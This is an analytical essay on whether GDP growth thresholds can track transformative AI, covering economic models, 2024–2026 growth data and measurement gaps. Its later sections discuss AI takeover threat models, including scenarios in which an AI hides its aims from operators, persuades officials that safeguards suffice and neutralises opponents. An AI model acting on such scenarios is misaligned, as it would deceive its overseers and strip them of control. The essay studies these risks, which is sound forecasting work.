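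Trammell's model gives exactly 400% because he chose functions that cancel out. Other functions would make growth speed up or slow down. The model shows that unlimited abundance of every existing good is compatible with ordinary growth, but not that this is likely. Trammell has no careful measurement of how spending on goods rises and falls, and told Ho he ought to look into it.

### A bottleneck that machines can't remove

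Machines can make everything in Trammell's models, including the new goods, but growth stays slow because people keep moving their spending to whatever is still scarce. In the interview he called this "Baumol after full automation", since economists name the haircut effect after the economist William Baumol. The usual reply to arguments about bottlenecks, that machines will eventually learn to do whatever job is holding growth back, therefore doesn't work against Trammell.

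In February 2025 Trammell gave an example in which full automation itself introduces the new good. Before AI, people consume one good, and output grows by 2% a year. AI then automates everything and makes a second good possible. For 14 years, productivity in both grows at a continuously compounded 30% a year. People already have enough of the first good, so they put the extra capacity into the second and end up with 66 times as much of it as of the first. After that, machines double their output of the first good every year but get no better at making the second. The first good is now one sixty-seventh of spending, so GDP grows by 1.5% a year, which is slower than before AI.

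In this example, real GDP growth stays above the 30% threshold for 14 years. But someone who looked only at later growth figures would see an economy growing more slowly than today's, even though its machines could double production of a familiar good every year.

Trammell thinks it would be absurd to say that bottlenecks had prevented AI from having radical effects in such a world, because robots would be multiplying at enormous speed and making far more of everything people make now. If GDP still grew slowly, it would be the wrong measure of AI's effects.

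### Robots that copy themselves

Trammell nevertheless thinks that full automation could well make GDP growth explode. Suppose there are K robots that can make anything, including more robots, and that each could build A robots a year. If their owners devote a fraction s of the robots' work to building robots, the number of robots grows at the rate

s × A

and so does output, even if technology never improves. If technology does improve, A rises and growth accelerates.

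A could become very large. Trammell notes that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold a year, even though each egg has to build a whole octopus alone, whereas robots could divide the work of building more robots across a long supply chain. If a tenth of all robot work went into building robots, the octopus rate would imply growth of 25,000-fold a year. He takes growth six or seven orders of magnitude faster than today's as a natural central case for a fully automated world.

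His other argument for an explosion is that machines could do whatever people would have done, only faster. At a hundred times human speed, they could fit the inventions of the next thousand years into ten. In the model where every good becomes free, the same speed-up would make each good free a hundred times sooner, and GDP would grow a hundred times as fast. For growth to stay slow, AI would have to change which goods people want and can have by enough to outweigh the extra speed. Growth could also stay slow if some kinds of research had to proceed one step at a time, however many machines worked on them.

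Trammell combines these considerations into rough odds. He gives about a 1 in 3 chance that something in fixed supply permanently holds GDP back before growth has risen more than tenfold. It might be a natural resource, beaches, historical artefacts, clear roads and flight paths, some aspect of government, or the human touch. Otherwise, he gives a 1 in 4 chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate. In total,

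1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2

Ten times today's rate is about 30%, so he gives even odds that peak growth never exceeds Davidson's threshold. By peak growth he means a rate that lasts while output grows at least tenfold, which takes almost nine years at 30%. A shorter burst of growth could still exceed the threshold.

The one-in-six chance of full automation without growth rising more than tenfold includes worlds in which regulation or slow adoption, rather than new goods, limits growth. In the earlier interview, Trammell said it would be "pretty weird" if new goods kept growth as low as it is now indefinitely. He found it more plausible that they might keep the growth figures unremarkable for a while after the world had begun to look very different.

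A government could also remove several of the bottlenecks on his list with a ban. If it banned people from renting out beaches and artefacts, nobody could spend money on them, and GDP growth would speed up again, but people would be worse off, as they would be if it banned string quartets.

### Orange juice and the feeling of speed

One response is to go back to fixed prices. In an update to his 2021 post, Wentworth agreed that old prices don't measure value, but thought they were the right way to estimate how crazy the future would look to someone today.

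Trammell's objection is based on Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, in which a substance freezes the world's oceans. If it had turned them into over a billion trillion litres of orange juice instead, the juice would be worth about ten million times the world's annual output at a dollar a litre. But the economy wouldn't have exploded in any sense that matters, because the benefit would be free orange juice for people near a beach. Chaining avoids this absurdity because the price of juice would collapse, though the chained figure for the year of the change could still be enormous.

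Trammell and Jones propose measuring welfare from what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. Economists scale this up into the value of a statistical life, and it should rise when life gets better, whether because of new goods, cleaner air or more freedom. Their formula is

growth in lifetime utility = growth in the value of a statistical life + ρ − i

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and i is the interest rate. For the United States from 1940 to 2024, their baseline figures are 6.0 + 1.0 − 4.7, or 2.3% a year, which makes lifetime utility almost seven times as high. A conventional calculation gives roughly a doubling. The measure is fragile, however. If the true interest rate was four percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, lifetime utility fell by more than half. Even the baseline has it declining by 0.5% a year since 1980, which is hard to believe.

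Trammell doubts that any single number can replace GDP. Energy use might measure how fast civilisation is consuming the resources of the universe, but other questions would need other measures. He tentatively grants that real GDP growth may be a reasonable index of how fast the world feels like it is changing. If people's spending on a good roughly matches the attention they give it, GDP growth gives most weight to the changes they notice most. Path dependence is not a serious problem for this purpose, since the order of events can affect how wild a period feels.

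That is a point in favour of growth thresholds, because a government is more likely to act when its citizens feel that everything is changing. But a technology can become powerful without accounting for much spending. Suppose armies spend 0.1% of world output on drones, and the price of drones falls by 90% in a year. They could buy ten times as many drones for the same money, which would raise chained world output by about 0.5%.

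## What the growth statistics show and miss in 2024 to 2026

World output has grown at about its usual pace since 2024, far below any of the growth thresholds. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) puts world growth in 2024 at 3.3%, and ABC News reports that the IMF now forecasts 3.1% for 2026. The American figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), and the 2026 figure is an IMF forecast.

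| Year | World growth | American growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| 2025 | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1% | 2.3% |

With war disrupting shipments from the Gulf, the IMF expects oil prices to rise by nearly 41% in 2026. AI is not the main cause of this year's slowdown, and the IMF thinks the AI boom is offsetting some of the damage.

According to the BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. An annual rate is what one quarter's growth would come to if it continued for a year, so the economy grew by about 1.1% in those three months. To match Davidson's 30%, both the US and the rest of the world would have to grow by 6.8% in three months. Econbrowser's blog post *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) puts average US growth since 1947 at 3.1%,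 so the third quarter was good but not extraordinary.

It may also look different in a year. The BEA first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%. For the last quarter of 2025, it started at 1.4% and then halved the figure to 0.7%. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) now includes a chart showing 0.2% for that quarter. Ordinary revisions can therefore add or remove about a percentage point of quarterly growth.

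AI advanced much faster over the same months. On 26 October 2026, three days before the BEA published its first estimate for the third quarter, OpenAI released work in which its AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a long list of three-part conditions. Many computer scientists had assumed that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of values, and had built other results on that assumption. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said an internal model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

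The refutations had almost no effect on GDP. National accounts treat research as investment and mostly value it at cost, so they include the salaries and computer time spent on a proof but not what the discovery is worth. That isn't obviously a mistake, since nobody sells the refutations and it may be years before an algorithm based on them saves anyone money.

Because GDP values research at cost, the same research can add less to GDP when AI makes it cheaper. Also in October, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Verifying one operating system kernel once took experts 20 person-years. If a company had paid engineers to do such work, their salaries would have counted in GDP as investment. If computer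 time costs less than the engineers, the same work adds less, unless statisticians adjust the price of research for the fall in its cost.

### Data centres under construction

So far, AI has affected GDP mostly through the money companies spend on building it. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion, equivalent to 2.4% of American GDP, although the companies spend some of it abroad. Investment in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in American output in the year to the last quarter of 2025, or a little over 0.4 percentage points.

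Growth of this kind depends on how much companies spend on AI, regardless of what the AI can do. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the models it runs turn out to be useless. If engineers could get the same performance from half as many chips, companies might buy fewer, and this improvement in AI could lower GDP growth for a while.

Much of the money invested in AI also goes abroad. Statisticians calculate GDP by adding domestic spending and exports, then subtracting imports. Econbrowser describes AI investment in the third quarter as a big contribution to growth, but a more modest one after subtracting imported equipment. This is the usual explanation for why such a large boom has raised GDP growth so little.

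### A chip that belongs to no country's GDP

Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) argues that this explanation is incomplete because some of the value that statisticians subtract as imports is American. Nvidia designs its AI chips in the United States, but foreign contractors make them. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, Nvidia pays the contractors $10,000 for each chip. While the chip is still abroad, Nvidia sells it for $40,000 to a foreign server maker, which sells it inside a server to an American data centre for $50,000. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value and the foreign companies $20,000.

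| | What the accounts should include | What they do include |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data centre's owner | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports (Nvidia's contribution) | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Total added to American GDP | $30,000 | $0 |

Statisticians subtract Nvidia's $30,000 as part of the import price, and they should also add it as an export. But the chips never leave the United States as exports, so customs officials have nothing to record. The contractors don't pay Nvidia for its designs, so there is no export of intellectual property either. The BEA has a category for goods that American firms buy and resell abroad, but it covers only goods resold in the same condition, and Nvidia's chips are assembled and packaged before resale.

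Taiwan, where most of the contractors are, counts only what its own companies earn, as international guidelines require. Nvidia's contribution is therefore not counted in any country's GDP or in gross world product.

Most American companies that manufacture abroad don't cause this problem. When Apple imports an iPhone for sale in the United States, the import price is what it paid the contractor, and Apple adds its markup afterwards. Epoch AI had an AI agent search more than 400 industry categories for similar gaps. The agent attributed about $140 billion to semiconductors and $4 billion to everything else combined, though Epoch AI doesn't consider the second figure reliable.

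Epoch AI estimated the effect on growth by using the operating income that Nvidia books in the United States as a stand-in for the missing value. On that basis, published figures for the past year understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points. If Nvidia's income keeps growing exponentially, the gap will reach almost two percentage points a year by the end of 2028. If the income levelled off, published GDP would still be too low, but its growth rate would be about right. If the income fell, published growth would be too high.

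The gap is small for the world as a whole. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so 0.3 percentage points of American growth amounts to less than 0.1 points of world growth. Even the 2028 figure would amount to only about half a point of world growth.

Gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes, provides a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate. In theory it equals GDP, but in practice it includes Nvidia's profits, so it should have grown about 0.3 points faster than GDP if nothing else differed. In the third quarter it grew 4.4%, only 0.1 points faster. That doesn't refute Epoch AI, because the income figures also have large errors. In September, the BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) put second-quarter income growth at 2.6%. By November the BEA had cut this to 2.3%, and that 0.3-point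 revision is as large as the gap Epoch AI was trying to measure.

The gap could last for years. In 2025 the IMF issued new guidelines under which sales like Nvidia's clearly count as American exports. The BEA considered a similar change about a decade earlier but made no plans to adopt it. The data were hard to collect, and critics objected that counting goods made overseas as American exports would undermine efforts to bring manufacturing home. The last time the United Nations updated its guidelines, the BEA took five years to implement them.

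### Treating AI as an island

The Nvidia gap concerns the value of chips. There may be a much larger gap in the value of what the chips produce. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimated how much AI the United States produces and how fast the quantity is growing. Their method has five steps:

1. They start with the electricity that AI data centres use, and convert it into hours of work by each type of chip.
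2. They multiply those hours by the price of renting each chip. This gives spending on computing of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.
3. They assume that half the computing goes into developing models and half into running them for users. Companies publish very little about the real split.
4. To adjust for quality when models run, they track the lowest price of a model at each level of benchmark performance. The price per token, roughly a fragment of a word, falls by about 97% a year. But models' answers also get about 2.2 times longer each year, so they put the fall in the price of AI output at 94% a year, or about sixteenfold.
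5. For developing models, they use an estimate that better algorithms triple what a given amount of computing can achieve each year.

Spending on running models rose about 2.4-fold in 2025. With prices falling sixteenfold, the quantity of AI output therefore rose about 39-fold.

To turn this into a GDP figure, Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all data centres and AI laboratories are on an island, which buys electricity and labour from the mainland and sells AI services back. They call the island's output "AI GDP".

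| Part of AI GDP | Value in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Computing used to develop models | +$110 billion |
| AI services | +$164 billion |
| Electricity | −$12 billion |
| Labour | −$11 billion |
| AI GDP | $251 billion |

Korinek and McKelvey estimated the figure for services by assuming that AI companies earn one and a half times what they spend on the computing that runs their models.

AI GDP is about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of America's scheduled passenger airlines and equivalent to about 0.8% of American GDP. It grew by about 145% a year before adjusting for quality. With the adjustment, it grew by about 2,600% in 2024 and slightly more in 2025. At 2023 prices, AI GDP would have been $31 trillion in 2025, about as much as the GDP of the United States. That figure is odd in the same way as valuing today's transistors at 1960 prices, because nobody would have bought nearly that much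 AI at 2023 prices.

For growth thresholds, it matters how much of this should have appeared in American GDP. Most AI output is an intermediate product, like the flour in Callen's loaf of bread. When a law firm pays for AI, GDP counts it only as part of the legal advice the firm sells. A better AI raises GDP only if clients get more or better advice, and the statistics understate growth only if they miss that improvement. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality gains had passed directly into final products, American growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They present these figures as an upper bound.

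The chaining formula gives about the same result for 2024. AI GDP in 2023 was about 0.15% of the American economy, so making it 27 times as large adds 3.9% to output at 2023 prices. The same increase adds only 0.3% at 2024 prices. The chained figure is about 2.1%, and nearly all of it comes from valuing AI at the much higher 2023 price.

Even the upper bound, which would put American growth at 4.8% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025, wouldn't meet a growth threshold. Four extra points of American growth would raise world growth by about one point, from the World Bank's 2.9% to around 4%. That is well below 7%, the lower of Nadella's two targets, let alone 20 or 30%.

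The true figure is probably far smaller. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that gains on benchmarks may not be gains in economic value. If a model passes the same test at a sixteenth of the price, their price index counts it as sixteen times as much output. But if an estate agent uses that model to write the same few emails as last year, customers are no better off. People also use powerful models for simple tasks, where a better model makes little difference. Korinek and McKelvey believe that AI output would still be growing extraordinarily fast even if they had somewhat overstated the improvement. They are probably right, since computing capacity alone more than tripled each year. But AI output can grow fast even if little of it reaches anyone outside the AI industry.

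### Free chatbots and earlier searches for missing growth

Many people pay nothing for AI. If a student uses a free chatbot to understand a chemistry problem, no sale takes place, and GDP doesn't include the benefit. Korinek and McKelvey avoid part of this problem by measuring computing instead of sales, so their estimates count free use as output.

Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues developed GDP-B to count such benefits, using experiments in which people choose between keeping a service and giving it up for a sum of money. They found that counting Facebook's benefits would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth. AI may well be worth more to its users than Facebook, but it would need to add about a hundred times as much to raise growth by five to eleven percentage points.

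If a billion people would each want $20 a month to give up free AI, the total would be $240 billion a year, or about 0.2% of world output. Even if all that value had appeared in one year, counting it in GDP would have raised world growth by about 0.2 percentage points that year and not in later years.

Economists have looked for missing growth before. Productivity growth has been slow for most of the past two decades, even as smartphones and free online services spread, and some economists suspected that the statistics left out the benefits. There was good evidence of errors in the price data. Korinek and McKelvey cite a 1999 study by Jerry Hausman, which found that official statistics overstated the rise in telephone prices by about 2.3 percentage points a year because they left out mobile phones. Later work by David Byrne and colleagues found that official figures greatly understated the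 fall in semiconductor prices.

But Byrne and two co-authors in 2016, and Chad Syverson in 2017, concluded that these errors were too small to explain the slowdown. If online services had been hiding growth, measured productivity growth should also have slowed most in the countries where people used those services most, but it did not.

Korinek and McKelvey accept that conclusion, and they don't claim that errors in measuring AI currently change the headline figures much. But they expect AI's future effects to differ from those of better chips and free online services. Those technologies helped people do things, so their benefits were limited by people's time and attention. AI could replace the people, which would remove that limit and allow much larger errors.

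This is a fair reason not to treat the older findings as final, but the same change could also make AI easier to see in GDP. Korinek and McKelvey point out that the price of AI now falls because each model competes with slightly older ones. Once AI can replace workers, buyers will compare its price with wages, and the price may stop falling so fast. AI output would then show up much more directly in GDP, perhaps quite suddenly. Korinek and McKelvey worry that a central bank used to low growth figures would be unprepared, which is partly why they want statistical agencies to start compiling separate accounts for AI now.

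### The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic

Company revenue is a cruder measure of AI's place in the economy, but it needs no adjustment for quality. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July 2026. That is equivalent to about 0.08% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates. Christiano thought takeoff would very likely be slow if AI revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars, at least a hundred times the two companies' combined revenue, before AI became transformative.

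The two companies' revenue overstates what they add to GDP, because part of it pays for computing and electricity that other companies supply. It also leaves out the rest of the AI industry and anything users gain beyond the price they pay. These corrections would have to be enormous to change the overall picture.

As in Christiano's model, a share this small can grow very quickly before it has much effect on world growth. Suppose the companies' revenue tripled every year and each extra dollar of revenue added a dollar to world output. This would add less than 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year, about 0.5 in the second, 1.4 in the third, 4 in the fourth and 11 in the fifth. Someone watching world output would see little unusual for three years, while revenue rose 27-fold, and would then have perhaps two years before growth approached Cotra's range.

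### Why growth is still near 3%

Slow adoption, stagnant sectors and accounting gaps could each help explain why growth has stayed so low while AI has improved so much. It matters which is responsible, because delays in adoption eventually end and statisticians can fix accounting gaps, but a stagnant sector could hold growth down permanently.

Accounting gaps can explain only a small part of the shortfall between measured growth and 20 or 30%. If Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound were correct for 2025, and the Nvidia gap came on top of it, American growth would have been about 6.4% instead of 2.1%. Both the upper bound and the assumption that the two gaps don't overlap are generous. Researchers can identify only Nvidia's 0.3 points with some confidence. The gaps would matter more with a lower threshold, such as 5% growth in rich countries, because an error of one or two points could then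 change whether growth met it.

Stagnant sectors explain even less at present. They cap measured growth when a product becomes so cheap that people spend a shrinking share of their money on it. But AI GDP rose from about 0.15% of the American economy in 2023 to 0.8% in 2025, even as the quality-adjusted price of running models fell sixteenfold a year. The share may fall later, as it did for computers, once people discover fewer new uses for AI and investors stop paying for so much of the computing. For now, AI is such a small part of the economy that its direct effect on growth would be small even if no other sector held it back. Bottlenecks inside firms may already matter, for instance where an AI writes code in minutes and a manager takes a week to approve it. But firms can reorganise that kind of work, so these bottlenecks are hard to distinguish from slow adoption.

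That leaves slow adoption as the main explanation. Firms may be slow to use AI that would already pay for itself, or the AI may not yet be good enough at the work they need, despite its test results. Korinek and McKelvey lean towards the second possibility when they write that current models are "only starting to become broadly useful across the macroeconomy". Growth would be near 3% in either case, so a forecaster can't use GDP figures to tell whether today's AI already meets Cotra's definition, which assumes full adoption.

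Wachter and Wachter treat the five big technology firms' spending as evidence of how much the firms expect AI to improve, because the firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with that spending. In their model, the spending implies between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra American growth in total by 2030, depending mostly on whether further breakthroughs arrive. Spread evenly over four years, the top of the range is about 12% a year on top of ordinary growth, well short of Davidson's threshold. The bottom is a little over 1% a year, about the size of the BEA's revisions to a single quarter's growth.

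## The argument that control could be lost before growth speeds up

If AI takes years to spread through the economy, people could lose control of it in the meantime, while world growth is still near 3%. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in December 2020 that this is a serious possibility, and he later called it probable. He has since worked at OpenAI, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, introduces him as executive director of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His argument in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* runs roughly as follows:

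1. People who want to reduce the risk from AI should plan around the point of no return, after which they have lost most of their ability to reduce it.
2. Faster world growth would be an effect of advances in AI.
3. The point of no return would also be an effect of advances in AI.
4. Growth and the point of no return may require different AI abilities, and may follow those abilities after different delays.
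5. So either one could come years before the other.

The argument shows only that the point of no return could come before growth speeds up, and further reasons are needed to claim that it probably will. Kokotajlo has given 9% a year as the kind of growth he has in mind, so he is asking whether people could lose control before growth reaches even a third of Davidson's 30% threshold.

### When it becomes too late

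Kokotajlo had defined the point of no return two months earlier, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. People choosing a career often asked him when AI might take over, since a plan that pays off in ten years is useless if the takeover comes in five. He thought they should ask when it would become too late to prevent one, and gave three examples:

- A company has built a superhuman AI but hasn't released it. Nobody knows how to make such an AI safe, and rivals will release their own before anyone can convince them of the danger.
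- Weaker AI systems have begun to speed up the economy. They make so much money that there is too much political opposition to slowing their development, and safety research has fallen far behind.
- AI persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously, even though AI isn't very capable at anything else.

In the second example, growth has already started to rise, and it helps bring about the point of no return because the profits create the political opposition. Someone watching the growth figures would get some warning there, but none in the other two examples.

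For someone trying to prevent a disaster, the last chance to act matters more than the date of the disaster. But this point of no return is much harder to observe than growth. Kokotajlo accepts that people may lose influence gradually, and may have begun to lose it years ago, so two historians could agree about every event and still date the point of no return ten years apart. His argument may show that growth is the wrong thing to watch, but it doesn't provide a number to replace it.

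### Two effects of the same cause

Kokotajlo finds that, besides AI, technologies such as space mining, fusion power and 3D printing are unlikely to speed up world growth in the next twenty years. Growth can also speed up AI, since richer customers and investors can pay for more chips. This effect complicates the argument but doesn't undermine it, because AI companies have raised enormous sums without unusually fast world growth.

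Suppose that AI gains the abilities needed for faster growth in year G, and that growth follows d_G years later. Suppose it gains the abilities that threaten human control in year P, and that the point of no return follows d_P years later. The point of no return comes first if

P + d_P < G + d_G

The two dates will be close only if the abilities arrive at similar times and the delays are similar, or if the differences happen to cancel out. Kokotajlo concludes that anyone who expects them to be close has to explain why. That seems fair, but the formula is symmetric between the two dates, so uncertainty about all four numbers makes a large gap more likely without making it more likely that the point of no return comes first.

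He favours that order mainly because people could lose control in many different ways, any one of which would be enough. If five independent routes each had a 10% chance of leading to the point of no return before growth sped up, the chance that at least one would do so is 41%. But the real routes aren't independent. Most of them require people to ignore or underestimate the danger, so if people avoid one, they are more likely to avoid the rest. Growth could also speed up by several routes, including robots, cheaper research and automated office work.

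Kokotajlo also presents a dilemma. If the important AI abilities all arrive together, AI goes quickly from useless to overwhelming, and growth figures come too late to help. If they arrive separately, the ones that raise growth could come before or after the ones that threaten control. The dilemma leaves out the possibility that abilities arrive gradually and at roughly the same pace, because the same general models keep getting better at many kinds of work. Growth would then be a fairly good guide to danger, and Christiano's view is close to this.

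### Why power might shift faster than output

New AI abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. Kokotajlo imagines a single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run and becomes the power behind a political faction. Many governments could afford that, but no firm would pay $365 million a year to replace an accountant. AI could speed up growth only once it was cheaper than the workers it replaced.

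That wait might be short. Korinek and McKelvey estimated that the price of AI output of a given quality falls about sixteenfold a year. At that rate, the AI's annual cost would fall to about $90,000 in three years. Cost alone wouldn't hold growth back for decades, but three years is still enough time for a political faction to win an election or carry out a coup.

Speeding up the whole economy could take longer than seizing power. Firms may have to design and test robots and other products, build the plants to make them, and compete with established companies that have already paid for their plants. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt have described how steam engines, electric motors and computers all required costly reorganisation, which can lower output at first. By contrast, Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo acknowledges that many wars last longer, but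 thinks politics can move even faster than war.

Kokotajlo thinks an AI could take control without conquering anything if it neutralised the people who might stop it. In 2020 he described them as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who write blog posts. If a company's safety method had failed, its AI would only have to support the senior people who already believed the method worked, which would be far easier than transforming the world economy. The opposition is less obscure now, and the Lawfare programme that featured Kokotajlo was about his detailed proposal for delaying superintelligence.

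AI development could also move faster than adoption. By the time one generation of AI has spread widely enough to raise growth, companies may have built several better ones, and any of them might be dangerous soon after it was finished. This is probably Kokotajlo's best reason, because it requires only that AI improves faster than firms can reorganise, not that AI is unusually good at politics or war.

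However, the same slow adoption might also delay the point of no return. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander defines this point as the time when people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thinks reaching it probably requires either superhuman AI in wide use or a much more powerful AI that has spread to some extent, though he doesn't know how far. People can switch off an AI in a laboratory more easily than one that runs their power stations and ministries. If AI has to be in wide use before it can threaten human control, d_P and d_G are partly the same delay. Alexander notes that an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion could be an exception.

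### Two scenarios that the doubling test misjudges

Kokotajlo thinks a takeoff is slow in the sense that matters if people get warnings, take the risk seriously and have time to respond before the point of no return. He describes two worlds in which Christiano's doubling test gives the opposite result from this criterion.

| | Slow adoption | A secretive government project |
|---|---|---|
| Before the point of no return | Weaker AI is very profitable, many groups have it and people are alarmed | A government takes over the country's big computing centres and builds human-level AI with one company |
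| How people lose control | A more powerful AI hides its aims and neutralises its opponents | The AI neutralises its opponents within a short time |
| World growth afterwards | Jumps from 3% to 300% a year | Rises gradually, with a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling |
| Takeoff by the doubling test | Fast | Slow |
| Takeoff in Kokotajlo's sense | Slow | Fast |

In the slow-adoption scenario, firms take several years to put each invention into use. Robots and self-driving cars that could raise growth already exist when the dangerous AI appears, but there are too few of them to affect world output. AI research then speeds up so much that far more powerful technology arrives before those robots and cars have spread.

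In this scenario, the government's AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is better than people at science and at predicting human behaviour, but worse at recognising and handling objects. It persuades officials that certain safeguards are sufficient. Those safeguards and a shortage of computing power then slow the AI down, so economic growth speeds up gradually, and only after it is too late to prevent the disaster.

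Both worlds are coherent, so the doubling test can't be a reliable guide to how much warning people will get. But their coherence doesn't show how often the test would fail. Kokotajlo expects the test to be correlated with the conditions he cares about, though probably not very strongly. The government scenario also depends on several special conditions. AI prices fall so fast that cost would hold growth back for only a few years, and any longer delay would have to come from the safeguards and the shortage of computing.

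The slow-adoption scenario requires fewer coincidences. The years since 2024 match the start of it quite well, since AI has become profitable and capable while world growth has stayed near 3%. They match the early years of Christiano's slow takeoff just as well, because AI revenue can triple every year for several years before it noticeably affects world output.

### European power in 1700

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. On Roodman's graph, world output in 1700 seems to be on the same path it had followed since antiquity. The industrial revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. But by 1700 Europeans already ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They dominated the oceans and had forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. In the year 1000 nobody could have said which culture would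 come to dominate the world. Kokotajlo thinks that by 1700 the answer was fairly clear and other peoples could no longer do much to change it.

The ships and guns that gave Europeans their power were also different technologies from the steam engines that later raised output. Christiano had compared a slow takeoff to the industrial revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo argued that if the comparison holds, people should expect something like the colonial conquests before growth visibly speeds up.

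Christiano objected that growth was already exceptional by 1700, especially in the countries that mattered. He used population as a proxy for output, which is reasonable for centuries when income per person changed little.

| Period | World population growth a year | United Kingdom | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.09% | 0.14% | 0.11% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.18% | 0.39% | 0.13% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.41% | 0.76% | 0.28% |

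Growth of 0.14% a year doubles a population in 500 years. If the world had grown that fast from 5000 BCE to 1000 CE, its population would have multiplied by more than 4,000. Standard estimates suggest it multiplied by closer to fifty. On these figures, Britain was growing unusually fast even before 1500, and its growth then sped up.

Kokotajlo replied that, in his own series for world output, 1700 was the first date at which an observer would have noticed a new era. But he agreed that growth in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world growth, since it should speed up there first. He also conceded that the precedent was weaker evidence than he had thought for a gap between the point of no return and the speedup in growth. In a later review of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he wrote that he takes Christiano's objection seriously.

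The Spanish figures support Kokotajlo's argument, though. Spain conquered much of the Americas in the sixteenth century, but its population growth rose only from 0.11% to 0.13% a year. But 1700 seems early for a worldwide point of no return. China and most of India were still outside European control, and Europeans colonised most of the African interior only in the late nineteenth century, long after British growth had sped up.

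Christiano also translated the precedent into modern terms. He said he wouldn't be surprised if American output doubled in fifteen years and then again in seven, with the world becoming obviously strange during the second doubling. Those doublings imply growth of about 5% and then 10% a year. People watching American growth would therefore have some warning, unless they were waiting for it to reach 20 or 30%.

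### Rules that hold until an AI can ignore them

Eliezer Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He argued that regulation would keep AI out of most of the economy, however useful it was. Rich countries could already raise output a great deal by admitting more migrants and allowing more housing, but their laws prevent it, and he expected those countries to restrict AI builders too.

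Faster invention doesn't help much when getting permission takes most of the time. Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, but getting approval to sell it took years, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. Similarly, limits on trade and on hiring foreigners would remain even with perfect machine translation.

Yudkowsky gave another example in a later discussion with Christiano and Cotra. A car that can drive itself in 99% of situations is almost worthless on ordinary roads. A society could build new cities with fenced roads where such cars would work well, but ours won't. He therefore expected world output to stay close to its trend until an AI became powerful enough to bypass the economy. Kokotajlo later added this possibility to his essay.

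The argument also needs a reason why AI would go from obeying the rules to ignoring them without a long stage in between. Yudkowsky's reason is that some abilities are of little use until they are complete. An AI that can hide 95% of its plans from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, but one that can hide all of them can act. The two AIs might be technically similar and only hours apart, but nobody would see a smaller disaster first.

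### Profits before danger

Christiano discussed the essay with Kokotajlo and still expected growth to speed up first. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano's most helpful point was that developers should be able to turn AI into products much faster than firms did with earlier technologies, so people could use each version widely in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. Christiano had made a related argument in his 2018 essay, where he wrote that AI was then slow to deploy and very powerful AI would be quick to deploy, so there should be AI in between that takes an intermediate time.

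This answers Kokotajlo's point about factories, at least for software. But shorter product cycles make growth speed up first only if they shrink faster than the time between generations of AI. Even if firms need one year to adopt a new system instead of five, adoption still falls behind if a much better system appears every six months.

Christiano's other argument is that investors would probably fund a profitable AI before anyone built a dangerous one. Suppose a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that would only transform it, and made six months of "absurd profits". Investors look for such opportunities. By the time anyone could build the dangerous AI, he expected, the industry would have put trillions of dollars into research, and no single laboratory could easily get far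 ahead.

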